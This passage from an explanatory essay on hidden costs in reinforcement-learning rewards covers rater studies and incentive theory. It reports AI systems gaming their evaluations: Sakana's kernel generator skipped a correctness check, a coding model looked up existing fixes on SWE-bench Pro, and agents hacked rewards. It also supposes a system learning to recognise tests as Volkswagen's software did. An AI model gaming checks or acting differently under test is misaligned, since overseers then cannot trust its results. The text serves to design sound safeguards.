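The penalties reduced needless movement but also made the joints stiffer. In the bottle-cap task, the fingers stayed almost straight and the success rate fell to zero. With the same relative weights, the success rate for handing over an object fell by only 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance because results varied widely between the five training runs.

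The comparison used only one pair of weights, and a smaller penalty might have kept the cap turning. Requiring a minimum task reward, as in the method of Bohez and colleagues, should also prevent this kind of collapse, because the policy could reduce torque only while still completing the task.

Human preferences preserved more of the success on these four tasks, but tuning the hands to look natural also lowered average success across all 17 training tasks, from 55% to 47%. The researchers expect human-like movement to save energy as well. This comparison covered only success and appearance, so a developer who wants low energy use would still have to measure energy use directly.

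### A number above the video

Showing raters the measurement seems to avoid having to choose a weight, because each rater can decide how much the cost matters. But raters may make little use of the measurement.

In their user study, Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare pairs of animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The volunteers supplied 400 choices for each training run. The screen showed each clip's cumulative return, the total of the task's built-in reward, above the animation. In comparisons like one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

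This is limited evidence about hidden costs, because the number was a score for the task and the researchers offered it only as a "soft reference" for close decisions. The volunteers may also have been right, since the built-in reward is just somebody's formula for opening a window well. But the study shows that people can be given a number and still decide by appearance.

Raters might give the energy figure little weight for several reasons. A rater who is watching the arm may not look at the number, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. A rater who does read "300 J" may have no idea whether that is a lot. Even one who understands it has to compare it with a much more vivid difference in movement. And a rater who doesn't pay for the energy may reasonably decide it isn't worth worrying about.

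A developer can measure how much the meter affects raters' choices by showing it to a random half of them. In the gait example, raters without the meter choose A 47.5% of the time. If raters with the meter choose A 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward 0.41 above B's. B is ahead by 0.1 on distance, so its extra 200 J must lower its reward by 0.51, or about 0.0025 m of distance per joule.

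The developer could use that figure as the weight in a penalty applied to every clip in training, including those that no rater sees. If the two groups of raters made the same choices, the display would have had no effect, and the developer would need to get the weight from somewhere else.

### When a weaker incentive is better

Measuring one hidden cost can make another worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic theory of this problem. Its main example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

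A factory worker paid for each item produced may neglect or abuse the machines, which is similar to a robot wearing out its gears.

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus rate is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the worker's personal cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

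If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the tasks don't compete, the bonus should be 1, the full value of the measured work. If each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of the other kind, the bonus should be 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much (B₂ = 2) and each unit of measured effort displaces 0.6 units of the other kind, the bonus should be −0.2, meaning the employer would do best to discourage the measured task slightly. The full formula moves the bonus closer to zero when measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

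Sometimes the best bonus for measurable work is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who can spend time on finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, or on working carefully, which the homeowner can't. They assume that the job is worthless without any care and that the builder is willing to work for a certain time without a bonus. Any bonus for promptness would then lead the builder to spend all of that time on promptness. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the time is divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes.

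The result is so extreme because the builder finds an hour on either task equally tiring. If the builder took some pride in careful work, a small bonus would do only a little damage.

An AI system doesn't get tired, but improving one measure of its behavior can still make another worse. A robot penalized for energy use could learn to land on stiff legs, which might save torque but send more of each impact through its gears. In the website study, the general accessibility instructions raised the measured accessibility score, but more of the features broke.

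Reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage, because a policy doesn't learn without a reward. The nearest equivalent is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the starting policy already does some unmeasured things well, perhaps because it learned from human examples, a stronger drift penalty helps preserve them. A policy that starts from random movements has no such strengths to preserve.

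Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that workers may manipulate the measurement, which is another reason for weaker incentives. In 1989, for example, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to earn a better performance rating.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how people can game an accurate meter. US rules limit how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a harmful pollutant, a new car may emit. Regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds.

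Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that employees had designed software in 2006 to recognise these tests. During a test, the car switched to a mode that met the standard, but on the road it emitted much more NOx, sometimes 35 times the standard.

Lower emissions on the road would have made the cars harder to sell. The larger, 3-litre engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let drivers go further between services. Buyers could judge the boot space for themselves but couldn't see the extra NOx.

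In 2012 engineers looked into hardware failures in cars with the smaller, 2-litre engine. They suspected that the cars had stayed in test mode on the road, which strained an exhaust system that wasn't designed for it. They changed the cheating software so that the cars started in road mode, and so that it also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during a test on rollers. Volkswagen later added this function to existing cars through a software update and told customers it was an improvement.

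Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the three vehicles they tested were Volkswagen diesels, and both emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed instructions in August 2015 and told regulators that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests.

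The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000 and the criminal penalty at $2.8 billion.

The people responsible acted knowingly, and no learning algorithm was involved. But a trained system could learn the same behaviour without anyone planning it, if it could tell tests from normal use and was penalised only during tests.

### Fast programs that weren't doing the work

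In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write *kernels*, small programs that each perform a single operation on a graphics chip, and then to rewrite them to run faster. The company aimed to reduce a hidden cost directly, namely the computing time and energy that AI models use.

The system tested each kernel for speed and correctness, kept a log of the better ones and combined their ideas. Sakana announced that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside reader then examined some of the kernels and found them bogus.

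Sakana accepted this within days. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company explained that the system had found a fault in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let it avoid the check for correct results.

A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that skips the work can show almost any speed-up. Suppose 95 kernels really are 1.5 times faster, while 5 skip the work and appear 100 times faster. The average speed-up is then 6.4, although the typical kernel is only 1.5 times faster. A search that keeps the fastest kernels makes this worse, because it selects the broken ones first. These numbers are invented, and some of Sakana's real speed-ups may well have been sound.

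Later systems have also scored well on a measure without doing what its designer intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes leading models that were asked to make real software faster and exploited the evaluation instead. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Greater capability alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

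### Protecting the meter

The two cases need different safeguards, because Volkswagen's software changed the behaviour that the meter recorded, while Sakana's system bypassed the check.

| Safeguard | Volkswagen's cars | The AI CUDA Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A meter outside the system's control | Regulators had one, and the cars still passed | Could have stopped kernels from avoiding the check |
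| Measurement in normal use | Exposed the cheating | Could reveal wrong results or a missing speed-up |
| Held-out tests | Could defeat the recognition of speeds, but perhaps not the steering check | Could catch kernels tuned to particular inputs, but not ones that avoid the check |

An *independent meter* is a meter that the system can't alter. For a program, this means running the timer and the correctness check where the program can't reach them, and comparing the program's results with those of a trusted version. For a robot, it means reading energy use from the battery's sensor, not from a figure the policy reports.

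Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied a similar precaution on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of looked-up fixes, which suggests that the model could solve many of those tasks itself and that reward hacking doesn't always mean a system is incapable of the real task.

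Financial independence also matters. Under its plea agreement, Volkswagen had to pay for an outside monitor for three years. The Department of Justice chose the monitor, and Volkswagen agreed not to employ the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards. Without that restriction, the firm might have gone easy on Volkswagen in the hope of future work.

Measurement in normal use is harder to game than a scheduled test, because a system can't limit its good behaviour to the test if any ordinary use might be measured. But it is less precise. Two road trips differ in traffic, hills and weather, and that variation could hide a small difference in emissions, though not a 40-fold one. To measure small differences, a developer would need either many measurements or a laboratory test to estimate the size of the effect, plus road tests to confirm that the laboratory figure is realistic.

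For a kernel, normal use means running inside a complete AI model. If an operation takes up 10% of the model's running time, making it 100 times faster should cut the total by 9.9%. If the total doesn't change, something is wrong with the claimed speed-up. This check is easy to run, and a kernel can't pass it by producing a false reading on a timer that covers only the kernel.

*Held-out tests*, which the developer keeps out of training, work well against a system that has learned the particular questions it was trained on. Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents a new set of kernel tests with more varied conditions, and reports that existing tests had loopholes and too little variety.

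Regulators published the sequence of speeds used in their emissions test, so the test was not held out. A secret sequence would probably have defeated the earliest version of Volkswagen's software, but the later version also used the steering wheel to detect tests. Held-out tests also become less useful with repeated use. If a developer tries fifty versions of a system and keeps the one with the best score, that version may only be better suited to those particular tests.

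The EPA announced screening for defeat devices a week after it accused Volkswagen. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that AI evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in automatically graded tests, because models may have learned to exploit them during training. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for studying this, reports explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

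If the best meter is impractical to use all the time, a developer can use a simpler one to compute the reward and check it against the best meter on a random sample. If the gap between their readings widens as training continues, the system is probably learning to exploit the simpler meter's errors, and the developer should stop training and find out how.

### Costs that no instrument measures

Some costs are missing from the reward because nobody can measure them. No sensor can measure how uneasy a robot makes the people who live with it, or predict whether a message drafted by a chatbot will damage a friendship. Satisfaction survey scores can serve as proxies for some of these costs, but they leave out people who don't answer and harm that users never notice.

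Other costs lie too far in the future to measure, so developers have to predict them. The formulas for motor temperature and tool life worked because physicists and engineers already understood heat and metal fatigue. Developers have no comparable formula for predicting costs to a friendship, and a made-up one would give the system something new to exploit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers use restrictions where they can't measure performance. A developer can do the same by limiting a robot's speed near people, or by having an assistant ask before it sends a message. Such rules are crude and will sometimes prevent something useful, but it is much easier to check whether a system has followed them than how somebody felt about its behavior.

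The developer can also optimise less. In the gait example, raising the drift penalty τ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the use of gait B from 73% to 52%. On average, the robot then covers about 2 cm less per run and uses about 41 J less energy, and the developer doesn't have to measure energy to get this saving. This works only because the starting policy used the wasteful gait less often than the optimised policy did.
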